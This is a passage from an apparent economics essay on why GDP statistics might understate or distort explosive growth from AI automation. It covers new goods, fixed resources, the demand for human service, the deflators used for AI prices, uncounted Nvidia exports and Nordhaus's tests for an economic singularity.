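Chained GDP can also misstate how much better off people are when spending shifts because of rising incomes or changing tastes. The economists David Baqaee and Ariel Burstein find that Baumol's cost disease matters twice as much for welfare in this case as when price changes cause the shift. Roughly speaking, people with today's incomes and tastes would have spent heavily on slow-growing services even at earlier prices, but chained GDP gives those services a small weight in the early years.

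### A different problem from missing consumer surplus

GDP undercounts the benefit of new products. If someone would have paid $1,000 for the first smartphone but bought it for $600, the national accounts record the $600 purchase but not the other $400 of benefit, which economists call consumer surplus. The undercount is largest for products that are free from the start, as software often is.

Trammell considers this one of the measurement issues that better data could fix, in this case surveys of how much people value each new product. Such data would not change the results in his own examples. In the two-good economy, good 2 appears at a price just too high for people to buy it, so there is no surplus to miss. Quartets likewise start from zero, with a negligible share of spending. In both cases, GDP growth falls even if statisticians observe every price and quantity correctly and count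 every benefit to buyers at launch.

Trammell and Jones propose measuring living standards without GDP. They use the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from how much extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. People who have more to live for will give up more money for safety, though they will also do so if money itself means less to them. Trammell and Jones use interest rates to separate the two:

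growth of lifetime utility = growth of the value of a statistical life + ρ − i

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and i is the interest rate. They find that lifetime utility in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, compared with roughly a doubling under conventional methods that pass consumption growth through a fixed utility function. One interpretation is that new and better goods have kept raising the ceiling on how well people can live. But the result is fragile. If the right interest rate were four percentage points above the rate on US Treasury bills, lifetime utility would have fallen by more than half.

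### A thousand years of invention in ten

Trammell also gives a strong argument on the other side. Suppose machines can do everything people do, but a hundred times as fast. They could then do in ten years everything people would have done in the next thousand, including all the discoveries, new products and social changes. New goods would also arrive and improve a hundred times as fast, so they wouldn't hold back growth any more than they would have otherwise.

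This argument holds even though chained GDP is path-dependent. Chained GDP depends on the order of events but not on how long they take, provided that the weights update often enough. If machines repeated the same history a hundred times as fast, GDP would reach the same final level in a hundredth of the time. In the model where every good becomes free, the time between a good's first sale and its abundance would shrink from 200 years to two, and GDP growth would rise from 2% to 200% a year. Growth would also rise a hundredfold in Horii's model if products both arrived a hundred times as often and improved a hundred times as fast after launch.

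The size of the effect depends on how much people would have achieved on their own. If GDP would otherwise have grown by 2% a year for a thousand years, it would have risen about 400 million-fold. Compressing that growth into ten years would multiply GDP more than sevenfold every year. If growth would have averaged only 0.2% a year, GDP would have risen about sevenfold in total, and compressing that into ten years would give growth of 22% a year, below the 30% threshold. Trammell notes that many economists assume today's growth would continue for a thousand years, but he doesn't find that obvious.

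He sees two other weaknesses. The first is that some research may have to happen in sequence. In the interview with Epoch AI, he pointed out that there is a limit to how much engineers can improve an assembly line in five minutes, however many of them a company hires. A new product that requires many slow steps could therefore stay scarce while the output of everything older explodes. The second is that machines might change the course of history instead of just speeding it up. For example, they might increase the number of new goods by more than they increase research, which could give people better lives but slower GDP growth.

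A related argument is historical. For thousands of years, more output fed more people, who produced more output and more ideas, and growth gradually accelerated. It slowed to a steady rate once people stopped using higher output to have as many children as possible. Robots that build robots would restart the cycle, so GDP growth might accelerate again. Trammell thinks this is possible but doesn't think it follows from history. Early economies grew mostly by making more of the same food and clothing people needed to survive, whereas modern economies grow largely by adding new goods, and an automated economy might do the same.

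New goods could also make GDP grow faster, because people might move their spending to products that machines can multiply especially quickly. If we reversed the last stage of Trammell's two-good example, so that productivity grew by 100% a year for good 2 and not at all for good 1, GDP would grow by 98.5% a year at first and by almost 100% later.

Trammell finds the argument from speed powerful. In his 2025 exchange with Riedel, he wrote that he would be surprised if the effect of new goods alone outweighed the general acceleration. He also told Epoch AI that it would be pretty weird if new goods kept growth as low as it is today indefinitely. He finds it more plausible that they could hold down measured growth for a while, when the world was already starting to look remarkably different.

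## Land, location and human service: what robots cannot multiply

Machines that could do every task still couldn't make another natural beach or another Roman coin. Trammell lists six kinds of things whose supply might stay fixed and hold back GDP growth for good:

- natural resources for use in production
- natural resources that people enjoy directly, such as beaches
- historical artefacts
- fast routes for people and their property, such as restricted road lanes or flight paths cleared for private jets
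- some aspects of governance
- the human touch, meaning services that people want from another person

A factory needs land, energy, minerals and permission to operate, so a shortage of any of them slows physical output along with GDP. A shortage of beaches or live theatre can slow measured growth without limiting factory output. Land can matter in both ways, since it provides sites for factories as well as scarce locations such as seafront.

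Governance limits production when only people may issue permits or settle disputes, because a thousand times more factories would have to wait for the same people. In the interview with Patel, Trammell said he expects such rules to be transitional. He thinks countries with much more efficient AI-run institutions would probably outcompete the rest.

### Land, energy and minerals

Erdil and Besiroglu compare how much energy and land people use with how much exists. The Earth receives about 4.4 × 10¹⁶ watts of sunlight, and people use about 4 × 10¹³ watts, so energy use could rise roughly a thousandfold. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand 67-fold, which Erdil and Besiroglu round to two orders of magnitude.

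Suppose there are no gains in efficiency, so that doubling output takes twice as much land and energy. If a resource allows output to rise R-fold, growth of 30% a year can last for

years = ln(R) ÷ ln(1.3)

| Resource | Room for expansion | Years of 30% growth | Years if output doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1,000-fold | 26 | 10 |
| Built-up land, rounded | 100-fold | 17.5 | 6.6 |
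| Built-up land, unrounded | 67-fold | 16 | 6 |

The last column uses Binder's estimate of the doubling time for a fully automated economy. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that these limits would permit explosive growth if the transition to full automation took 20 years or less. The formula gives a cut-off closer to 17 years for land.

Even a tenfold error in the estimates would change how long explosive growth could last by less than nine years. Keeping half of all habitable land for farms and forests would shorten it by only 2.6 years. If output per square kilometre rose 5% a year, growth could last about 22 years instead of 17.5. Land and energy are therefore unlikely to stop explosive growth from starting, but on Earth they could end it within a few decades.

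The totals don't show how quickly an economy could start using resources. Opening a mine takes time, and the best ore may run out first. Mining makes up only 1.2% of US GDP, according to Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI. But a small share today is weak reassurance that minerals won't limit growth. If mines couldn't expand at all and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between minerals and everything else were 0.5, total output could rise at most 83-fold.

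People have often found substitutes when a resource became expensive. Trammell notes that they moved from animal power to coal, oil, gas and solar energy, and learned to grow food on less land. Davidson and Hadshar, in *The Industrial Explosion*, guess that resources won't be a bottleneck because shortages have never capped GDP growth. A reader objected that for most of history people lived at the limit of what their land could feed, and that growth would have been much faster with endless good land. The objection is fair, since modern growth has got around resource limits for only a few centuries, at rates far below 30% a year.

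Erdil and Besiroglu also make a rough estimate from history. Growth has sped up by about one and a half orders of magnitude since farming began, with one major bottleneck along the way: population growth stopped keeping pace with output. A simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck appearing before growth speeds up by a further order of magnitude. They think the true chance is substantially lower, partly because replacing human workers with AI could produce a burst of growth even if land or energy later became scarce.

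### A fixed supply with a rising price

Suppose the rent on a seaside flat rises from $2,000 a month to $20,000 while the flat stays the same. Statisticians record a tenfold rise in price and no change in quantity, so the flat adds nothing to real growth. If its rent has risen faster than total spending, its share of GDP also rises, which pulls average growth down further.

Things that robots cannot multiply can dominate GDP only if GDP counts them. When a collector sells an old painting, GDP includes the auction house's fee but not the price of the painting. Likewise, GDP includes the rent that tenants pay for land but not the price of a plot when it is sold. Artefacts and land could therefore make up most of the world's wealth without dominating GDP.

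Trammell's Forethought essay shows how a good that people barely need can take over spending. A person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human service. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human service at most one. Suppose everyone always has one unit of human service, while machine-made goods start at one unit per person and grow by 50% a year.

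| Year | Human service's share of spending at year's end | Real GDP growth in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 44% |
| 2 | 13% | 43% |
| 3 | 24% | 40% |
| 4 | 53% | 29% |
| 5 | 91% | 11% |
| 6 | 99.7% | 1% |

People soon have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them, so they bid up the price of human service. After six years, the robots have not slowed down and people have 11 times as many machine-made goods, but GDP is only 4.2 times its starting level and has almost stopped growing.

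Suppose the government had banned paid human service at the start. At the old prices, GDP would have dropped by 9%, then grown by 50% a year, reaching about ten times its original level by the end of year six. Yet people would have been worse off every year, with the same machine-made goods and no human service. Trammell argues that banning human labour and the rental of beaches and historical artefacts would make GDP explode again but would be bad policy.

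We can test whether a scarce good limits output or only changes the weights in GDP by asking whether robots would produce less without it. A ban on mining, for example, would reduce their output because factories would run out of materials.

### The case for a human provider

Imas expects richer people to spend more in what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them. He includes the work of teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and performers. A machine could do most of this work. In his example, AI handles a doctor's paperwork and phone calls, but patients still pay extra for a doctor to deliver the diagnosis and offer support.

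Imas's *What will be scarce?* cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that attributes more than 75% of past shifts in spending between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changing prices. If people want more human service as they get richer, spending could move towards it even if robots made every other good cheaper at the same pace. In a 2022 US survey, the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

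Trammell replied that what the rich buy today is weak evidence of what everyone will buy when they are richer. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer, but performers still receive almost none of total spending. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of GDP. An economist in medieval Mongolia might have predicted that people with enough horses would spend the rest of their money on singers, but they bought new goods such as cars.

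Imas answers that the relational sector is much broader than performance, and that its industries employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. But that figure is weak evidence of how much people value a human provider, because no machine can yet do most of those jobs. Parents might prefer a human teacher at any price, or they might hire one only because machines still teach worse.

Trammell also argues that human service takes up customers' time, which they could spend on something better. If an hour of machine-made entertainment were twice as enjoyable as an hour with a human performer, people would turn down the performer even if the show were free.

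He also expects other scarce things, such as land, to compete with human service for people's money. That competition matters for wages but makes little difference to GDP growth. If everyone spent less on ballet and more on beachfront rent, performers would earn a smaller share of income, but GDP would still grow slowly because the supply of beaches is also fixed.

The supply of human service is less fixed than the supply of land. If a tenth of workers provide it today and everyone else joins them, its quantity can rise tenfold. A doctor who sees each patient for five minutes instead of 30 can see six times as many, and a single chess match between two people can entertain a billion viewers. Supply is most limited for services that require one person's undivided attention.

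### What people pay for human work

In the survey *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a person. Experiments with real money have produced much weaker results.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the opening of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed that Brown had written it, and the experimenters told the rest that ChatGPT had. To read the ending, participants could offer part of a 50-cent bonus or up to six minutes of typing. The group that knew about the AI rated the story clearly lower, but the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents, or about 1%, and their offers of time were also nearly equal. Even the 36.6% who said they would pay more for human writing didn't do so. However, participants made their offers halfway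 through the story, when they might already have wanted to know the ending.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a market for computer games with 1,025 participants across three studies. Human designers improved simple games by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions. Another AI system designed games by itself, with a single instruction and no chance to test the result. Buyers could offer up to $1 to play a new game instead of the plain original. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human designers'. Games by 180 people from creative professions also sold for less than the AI's.

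The experimenters told some buyers who had designed each game. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling buyers that their payment would go to the human designer didn't help the human-designed games either. Buyers couldn't tell on their own who had designed a game, since they gave the AI's games a 59% chance of being human designs and the actual human designs 58%.

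In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to that of an AI-made one. (Imas told Patel that the number of copies made no difference for AI art, which doesn't match the 21% in his essay.) This is better evidence that people will pay for human work, but they valued its rarity. An artist who made a thousand times more prints would destroy the premium, so this kind of demand can raise prices without adding much to real growth.

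None of these experiments tested personal care, where the case for a human provider seems strongest, or measured how the premium changes as machine-made goods get cheaper. If a human therapist costs $100 and an equally effective AI costs $1, a patient has to value the human presence at at least $99 to choose the therapist. Imas acknowledges that there is almost no data on such choices. He proposes asking people what they would pay for a service with and without a person doing a particular task.

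People might also use the law to keep human workers. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. According to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, respondents accepted automation in about 30% of the occupations today, and in 58% if AI became better and cheaper than people. Most respondents might support restrictions in the other 42%, though Friis and Riley did not ask what they would pay to keep people in those jobs.

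### How much growth a preference for people would allow

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that people will want humans to do some jobs, just as they still pay to watch human chess players even though computers play better. They doubt that this would prevent explosive growth. They guess that people would insist on a human for 5% to 10% of today's tasks, and that the elasticity of substitution between goods (σ) is about 0.7. Even in their pessimistic case, with 25% of tasks and a σ of one-third, output could rise eightfold.

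Their figures assume that displaced workers move freely into the jobs reserved for people. The gains are much smaller if nobody moves.

| Initial share of human-only goods | σ | Gain if workers move | Years of 30% growth | Gain if nobody moves | Years of 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | 21,700-fold | 38 | 1,090-fold | 27 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 2,150-fold | 29 | 215-fold | 20 |
| 10% | 1/3 | 32-fold | 13 | 3.2-fold | 4 |
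| 25% | 1/3 | 8-fold | 8 | 2-fold | 3 |

With their preferred values, explosive growth could last for decades either way. In the pessimistic case, it would end within eight years, or within three if displaced workers stayed idle. Growth of 30% could last at most five years if σ were one-third and the 42% of occupations in which Americans resist automation also accounted for 42% of spending.

These calculations hold σ constant, so they may be too optimistic. In Trammell's example, human service starts at only 9% of spending, but GDP can never rise much beyond 4.2 times its original level because people quickly have enough of everything else. New machine-made goods could raise that limit.

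Erdil and Besiroglu add that AI systems might one day own property and buy things for themselves. GDP would then reflect the AI systems' preferences too, and they might not care whether a human provides a service.

They also point out that energy use, chip production and military strength could explode even if a preference for human service held GDP down. The economy could then reach its physical limits before GDP had grown much. In the earlier example where AI goods kept 10% of spending, their output rose a thousandfold in ten years while real GDP rose only 2.4-fold. If making those goods took nearly all the world's energy from the start, energy use would reach its limit within those ten years.

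## What statistical offices would record

The growth rates in the earlier examples are calculated with perfect information, but statistical offices work from surveys, customs records and company accounts. They could report slow growth because people spend little on AI goods, or because they miss part of what the machines produce.

### Following an AI service through the accounts

A household that pays $20 a month for an AI assistant adds $240 a year to consumption. If a firm buys the assistant, the result depends on how it gets the software. The BEA staff paper *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) covers three cases.

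- A telecommunications company pays $100 for an AI customer-service system. The whole $100 counts as investment, and GDP rises by $100.
- The company builds the system itself. The accounts include $50 of investment in research and $50 in software, so GDP again rises by $100, although the company has bought nothing.
- A software firm pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. The $25 is an intermediate input. GDP rises by $100, of which $25 arises at the AI company and $75 at the software firm.

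If the code generator in the third case became ten times better and the program still sold for $100, nominal GDP would not change. Real GDP would rise only if statisticians noticed that customers were getting a better program.

A service that is free to its users adds nothing to household consumption. Suppose a company buys $10 of electricity to answer people's questions for free. The power company's contribution to GDP rises by $10 and the AI company's falls by $10, so the total stays the same. According to *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025), OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard plan and an estimated 400 million weekly users in May 2025, so about 96% of its users were not paying for that plan.

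In an automated economy, GDP could also understate the software that firms make for themselves. Statisticians often value this software at cost, and Coyle and Poquiz point out that this method stops working when AI can produce software, designs or films for almost nothing. Suppose a firm's programmers used to write $50 million of software a year for its own use, and AI agents now write the same software for $1 million. Valued at cost, the firm's investment has dropped by 98%. If the statistical office adjusts for prices with an index based on programmers' wages, real investment also drops by 98%, although the firm gets as much new software as before. Robots that build robots for their owner would raise the same problem. Market prices would be a better guide, but many of these products have no close equivalent on sale, and Coyle and Poquiz note that there is no agreed definition of one unit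 of a song.

Firms also spend money adapting their work to AI. Brookings' *Counting AI* argues that GDP understates AI's impact partly because the accounts treat much of such spending as a running cost instead of an investment. It adds that the accounts leave out harms such as lost privacy and greater cyber risk.

Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the US accounts have no separate line for AI. BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year. These statistics would make AI easier to see, but the lack of a separate line doesn't lower total GDP, which already includes AI sales under headings such as software and data processing.

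### How a deflator turns spending into quantity

Statisticians can rarely count how much of a service people buy. They usually measure spending and divide it by a price index called a deflator:

change in quantity = change in spending ÷ change in price

If spending on AI assistants doubles while their price halves, the quantity bought rises fourfold, but statistical offices will record only a doubling if their price index misses the fall in price.

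Prices are hard to track when products keep improving. Suppose an AI model costs $10 per million tokens, and a year later a much better model goes on sale beside it at the same price. A matched-model index compares each model's price only with its own earlier price, so it shows no change. A hedonic index uses the prices of many models to estimate how much more buyers pay for better ones. If the better model would have cost $20 a year earlier, the hedonic index falls by half. The US consumer price index for computers fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, according to Conversable Economist, but spending per computer didn't fall that much because people bought better machines.

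Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) measures how much the choice of method matters for AI prices. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 text and code models, mostly from archived web pages, and used 4,605 test scores to estimate the capability of 782 models. He then estimated a monthly index of the price of a given level of capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026 the index fell by about 40% a year, while matched-model methods showed a fall of only 7%. Posted prices rose slightly on average, so the whole decline came from better models going on sale. In the three months when the index moved most, models already on sale contributed almost nothing to the change.

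The 40% estimate is uncertain, with a margin of error from 10% to 59%. Other reasonable ways of handling errors in the capability scores give central estimates between 47% and 59%. When Zhu dropped six tests whose answers may have leaked into training data, the central estimates dropped to between 29% and 32% a year. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but a hedonic index also depends on how far apart their scores are. The index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu also couldn't establish that the price of a completed task, which is closer to what buyers care about, had fallen.

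US statistical agencies account for quality change in software differently. According to Zhu, the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for software in the consumer price index, without hedonic adjustment. Highfill and colleagues report that the Bureau of Economic Analysis adjusts its own packaged software index for quality and has begun using a private company's quality-adjusted prices for cloud computing.

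A bad deflator distorts measured growth more when AI's share of final spending is larger. Suppose nominal spending on AI goods stays constant, the rest of the economy doesn't change, and the office records a 7% annual fall in AI prices. The table compares the growth it would publish with true growth if quality-adjusted prices fell by 40%, which is Zhu's estimate, or by 94%, which is another estimate described below.

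| AI goods' share of final spending | Published GDP growth | True growth if prices fall 40% | True growth if prices fall 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 5.2% | 32% |
| 36% | 2.6% | 20% | 175% |

In the table's middle row, a bad deflator could hide explosive growth almost completely. The table applies only to final goods. If the office misses an improvement in an AI service that hospitals buy, it understates the AI industry's output and the hospitals' inputs by the same amount. Total GDP is wrong only if the office also misses the improvement in patients' treatment.

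### A 24-fold rise in AI output

The 94% figure comes from *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), which estimates the total output of AI in the United States.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Computing capacity, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| Growth in quality-adjusted AI output | | 2,290% | 2,271% |
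| "AI GDP" in current dollars | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| Growth in real "AI GDP" | | 2,600% | 2,658% |

Korinek and McKelvey start from estimates of how much electricity AI data centres use. They work out how many hours the chips run from the power each type draws, then use hourly rental prices to convert those hours into spending. Separate data on chip sales give broadly similar results. Companies publish little about how they use their chips, so Korinek and McKelvey assume that half the computing goes to answering users and half to training and research.

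For the half that answers users, the estimate uses the cheapest model at each level of performance on OpenRouter. The price per token fell by 97% a year, but answers to test questions also became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the effective price fell by 94%. A dollar therefore bought about 16 times as much as a year earlier, and since spending rose 2.4-fold in 2025, output rose about 39-fold. For training, computing capacity tripled and better methods made each unit of computing go about three times as far, so output rose almost ninefold. Together, the two halves produced about 24 times as much as the year before.

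Korinek and McKelvey also propose a new statistic, AI GDP. It is the GDP of an imaginary island that contains every data centre and AI lab, imports electricity and human labour, and exports AI services. For 2025, they add $164 billion of AI services and $110 billion of investment in training new models, then subtract $23 billion for imported electricity and labour. New chips add nothing because they count as both investment and imports, which cancel out. Some of the inputs are rough guesses. For example, they assume that revenue from AI services is 1.5 times the cost of the computing, and that the labour needed to provide those services is 10% of that cost.

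At 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 is $31 trillion, about as much as the entire US economy. This is another example of the distortion caused by valuing output at old prices.

Spending on AI computing was about 0.3% of US GDP in 2024 and 0.7% in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that the quality gains would have added at most two percentage points to GDP growth in 2024 and four in 2025 if they had passed fully into final products. A Fisher index that compares 2024 and 2025 directly also gives about four points for 2025, partly because it values the new output at 2024 prices. With weights that update continuously, a 24-fold rise in AI output adds only about 1.5 points. A 48-fold rise with the same spending would have added about a third of a point more.

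Even 1.5 points is an upper bound, because higher test scores may not make a model proportionally more useful. Conversable Economist argues that extra speed and power may be worth little to users beyond a certain level. Using Zhu's 40% fall in prices as the deflator would also reduce the 2025 rise in the output of AI services to users from 39-fold to about fourfold. The two estimates differ partly because Korinek and McKelvey follow the cheapest model at each level, while Zhu uses the list prices of all the models he can score. At 2025 spending levels, the choice between them changes GDP growth by about half a point at most.

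Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that measurement errors materially distort today's headline figures. They are more concerned about what happens if AI becomes a close substitute for human labour. Buyers might then compare its price with wages instead of the price of last year's model, so prices would fall more slowly and growth in capacity could show up in GDP quite suddenly. That would require AI's share of spending to rise, which depends on demand for what AI produces.

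### Nvidia's missing exports

Imports only partly explain why the AI investment boom has added so little to US GDP. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) shows that the official figures also leave out most of the value Nvidia adds by designing chips.

Suppose Nvidia pays a Taiwanese manufacturer $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. An American data centre then buys the finished server for $50,000. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value in the United States, so GDP should rise by $30,000. Instead, the accounts record $50,000 of investment, subtract $50,000 of imports and show no gain. They omit a $30,000 export. Customs records don't include it because Nvidia sells the chip while it is still abroad, and no licence fee appears because the manufacturer never pays for the design.

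Epoch AI estimates that this lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. If Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially, the gap would reach almost two points a year by the end of 2028, though this projection only extends the recent trend. The error lowers measured growth only while the missing profits are rising relative to GDP. If they settled at a constant share of GDP, measured GDP would still be too low, but its growth rate would be right.

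Taiwan's accounts correctly leave out Nvidia's share of the value, so it is missing from world GDP as well. It does appear in gross domestic income (GDI), which adds up wages, profits and taxes and should in theory equal GDP. But real GDI grew at an annual rate of 4.4% in the third quarter of 2026, only 0.1 percentage points faster than GDP, according to BEA. This is weak evidence against Epoch AI's estimate because GDI has its own errors, such as income hidden from the tax authorities.

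Fixing the problem would require new data and a political decision. International guidelines already call for counting such sales as exports. BEA has not done so, partly because the data are hard to collect and partly because critics objected that counting chips made abroad as American exports would interfere with efforts to promote domestic manufacturing. BEA took five years to adopt the previous set of UN guidelines, long enough for an economy that doubled annually to grow 32-fold.

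### Whether agencies would miss an explosion

Erdil and Besiroglu think it unlikely that measurement errors would hide explosive growth. They accept that statistical agencies are slow to include new products, may survey too rarely to catch a short burst of growth, and misjudge quality. But these errors would hide an explosion only if they were large, were all in the same direction, and persisted despite being predictable.

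Their main evidence comes from revisions, the corrections agencies make to early GDP estimates as fuller data arrive. Studies of the G7 countries found that early figures were not systematically too high or too low, though individual revisions can be large. BEA first put US growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4% and raised it to 4.3% a month later.

Leaving out free products also seems to have had little effect on measured growth. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that including free content would have raised measured annual US growth by about 0.03 percentage points between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5%. They also expect statistical agencies to adapt, since agency budgets would probably grow with the economy and the agencies could use AI.

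Evidence from revisions gives limited reassurance, because revisions compare one official figure with another and both can contain the same mistake. Nvidia's exports, for example, are missing from both the early and later estimates. The studies show that early surveys are a fair guide to the final figures, but they don't show that the final figures are complete.

Slow updates can also bias official statistics. Korinek and McKelvey cite the economist Jerry Hausman, who found that the official US index overstated telephone price inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because it was slow to include mobile phones. They accept that such errors were too small to explain the productivity slowdown of the past two decades. But they argue that AI could be different because earlier technologies mostly helped people work, so human time limited how much output the statistics could miss. That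 limit would weaken if AI replaced human labour.

The estimate for free content may not apply either, because it covers a period before AI could do professional work. If families replaced human tutors costing $2,000 a year with free AI tutors that taught equally well, measured consumption would fall by $2,000 a year per family until they spent the money on something else.

Erdil and Besiroglu's case is weakest in an economy where products come and go between surveys. Suppose a product goes on sale in January and takes 20% of spending for most of the year while its output rises a hundredfold. By December, a newer product has taken nearly all its customers. With continuously updated weights, the first product alone multiplies real GDP by 100^0.2, or about 2.5. An office that compares one December with the next sees no spending on the product in the first and almost none in the second, so it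 records almost none of this growth, and it could repeat the error every year.

Infrequent comparisons can also exaggerate growth. With Korinek and McKelvey's figures, comparing 2025 directly with 2024 raises the gain from 1.5 points to about four. The direction of the error depends on whether fast-growing products stay on sale long enough to appear in both surveys. This supports Erdil and Besiroglu's more modest conclusion that measurement problems should make us less confident in either outcome. Even someone who is sure that explosive growth won't happen should allow that agencies might report it.

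Agencies could survey more often. Zhu built a monthly price index largely from public web pages, without outside funding, and an office with thousands of AI agents could do the same for every product sold online. Rules and definitions change much more slowly. Countries took decades to start counting research as investment, according to Korinek and McKelvey. The new international standard for national accounts, agreed in 2025, recognises AI as a distinct type of software, but countries will take several years to adopt it. In the Technology Policy Institute interview *Beyond GDP, with Diane Coyle on Two Think Minimum*, Coyle called the changes "very incremental" and said she had hoped for more.

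Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of economic output counts only figures from agencies with adequate surveys. If an office surveyed once a year while whole industries appeared and disappeared, its slow growth figures wouldn't count as evidence against explosive growth. Their argument therefore supports a claim about what good agencies could measure better than it supports a forecast of what the published figures will show.

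### What better data could fix

Statistical offices could recover much of the missing growth. Nvidia's accounts already show its profits, and sellers' websites show when a better model goes on sale at the old price. More frequent surveys would catch short-lived products.

Quality is harder to measure because test scores don't show how much an improvement is worth to buyers. A hedonic index can estimate this when many similar models are on sale at once. It helps much less with a product that has no close rivals, such as the first drug to cure a disease.

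Better data would solve only part of the problem of measuring free services in GDP. Surveys could measure what a free AI tutor was worth to families when it first appeared. But if the tutor is always free, families use it until another lesson is worth nothing to them. Even perfectly measured GDP would then give additional lessons no weight, however many the machines could provide.

Perfect data also wouldn't remove the path dependence that new goods can cause, and it wouldn't give more weight to AI goods that people spend very little on, even if the output of those goods doubled every year.

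## What present data and forecasts indicate

If machines were beginning to take over production, their owners would earn a growing share of income, and output per worker would rise faster. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, identified which official statistics should change and checked them for the United States. He defines a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year, compared with 30% for explosive growth.

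### Nordhaus's tests

His model has two inputs, labour and information capital, which covers computers, software and similar assets. Output grows at the rate

g = α × growth of effective capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

where α is capital's share of income. Effective capital rises when there are more machines or when each machine does more. Around 2015, α was roughly 40% in the United States. At that level, with labour constant, effective capital would have to almost double every year for output to grow by 30%. With α at 80%, growth of 39% in effective capital would be enough.

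If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, capital's share of income rises as machines multiply. Because machines also help to make machines, growth then keeps accelerating. Nordhaus ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, constant labour and machines that improve by 10% a year. In it, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share passes about 80%, and rises beyond the range of the chart after about 70 years.

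A draft of his paper, with data to about 2015, gives these results.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour exceeds one | It is near one, and the data can't show on which side |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 |
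| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Capital fell slowly relative to output after 1960 |
| Information capital approaches 100% of all capital | Its share rose, although computers lost share in the latest years |
| Industries that use computers show surging productivity, if statisticians have missed improvements in the computers | There was no broad surge |

Only the third and fifth rows show evidence for a singularity, and neither indicates that one is near. At the recent pace, capital's share would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to dominate. Nordhaus calls such projections primitive. He also didn't know why capital's share had risen, and some economists suspect that much of the increase comes from housing or measurement errors.

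Capital's share of income is an imperfect guide to GDP growth because it includes rent on land. If robots made everything but people spent most of their money on beachfront flats, capital's share could approach 100% while GDP barely grew.

On the demand side, Nordhaus also tested whether people spend a larger share of their money on the things that get cheaper fastest. Overall, they spent a slightly smaller share, which lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Digital and other "new economy" services did gain share as their prices fell, but he found no consistent sign that demand for them was elastic. On this evidence, σ between fast-improving goods and everything else was a little below one, though the test covers a period when machines could do far less than they can now.

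Trammell told Epoch AI in October 2025 that he had updated the tests, added a few similar series, and found them all as flat as before.

### Tracing income through a supply chain

Trammell also looks at the network-adjusted capital share of individual goods, because a national average could hide an industry that had almost stopped using human labor. This share is the fraction of spending on a good that goes to owners of capital, whether at the firm that sells it or at any supplier along the chain.

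In his example, which uses invented numbers, a customer pays $5 for a coffee. The café's staff get $1, its owners get $1, and the suppliers of beans, cups and electricity get $3. If every supplier divides its revenue in the same proportions, workers get 60 cents of that $3, owners get 60 cents, and suppliers further back get $1.80. Over all the rounds, workers and owners each get $2.50, so the network-adjusted capital share is 50%.

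If robots replace the café's staff and the price stays the same, the owners get $2 directly and capital gets another $1.50 through the suppliers, so capital's share rises to 70%. The other 30% still goes to people such as farm workers and lorry drivers.

For industry i, the calculation is

nᵢ = cᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼnⱼ

where nᵢ is the network-adjusted share, cᵢ is the part of each dollar of revenue that goes directly to the industry's own capital, and aᵢⱼ is the part that it spends on inputs from industry j. US official tables provide these figures for about 87 industries, and a computer can solve all the equations together.

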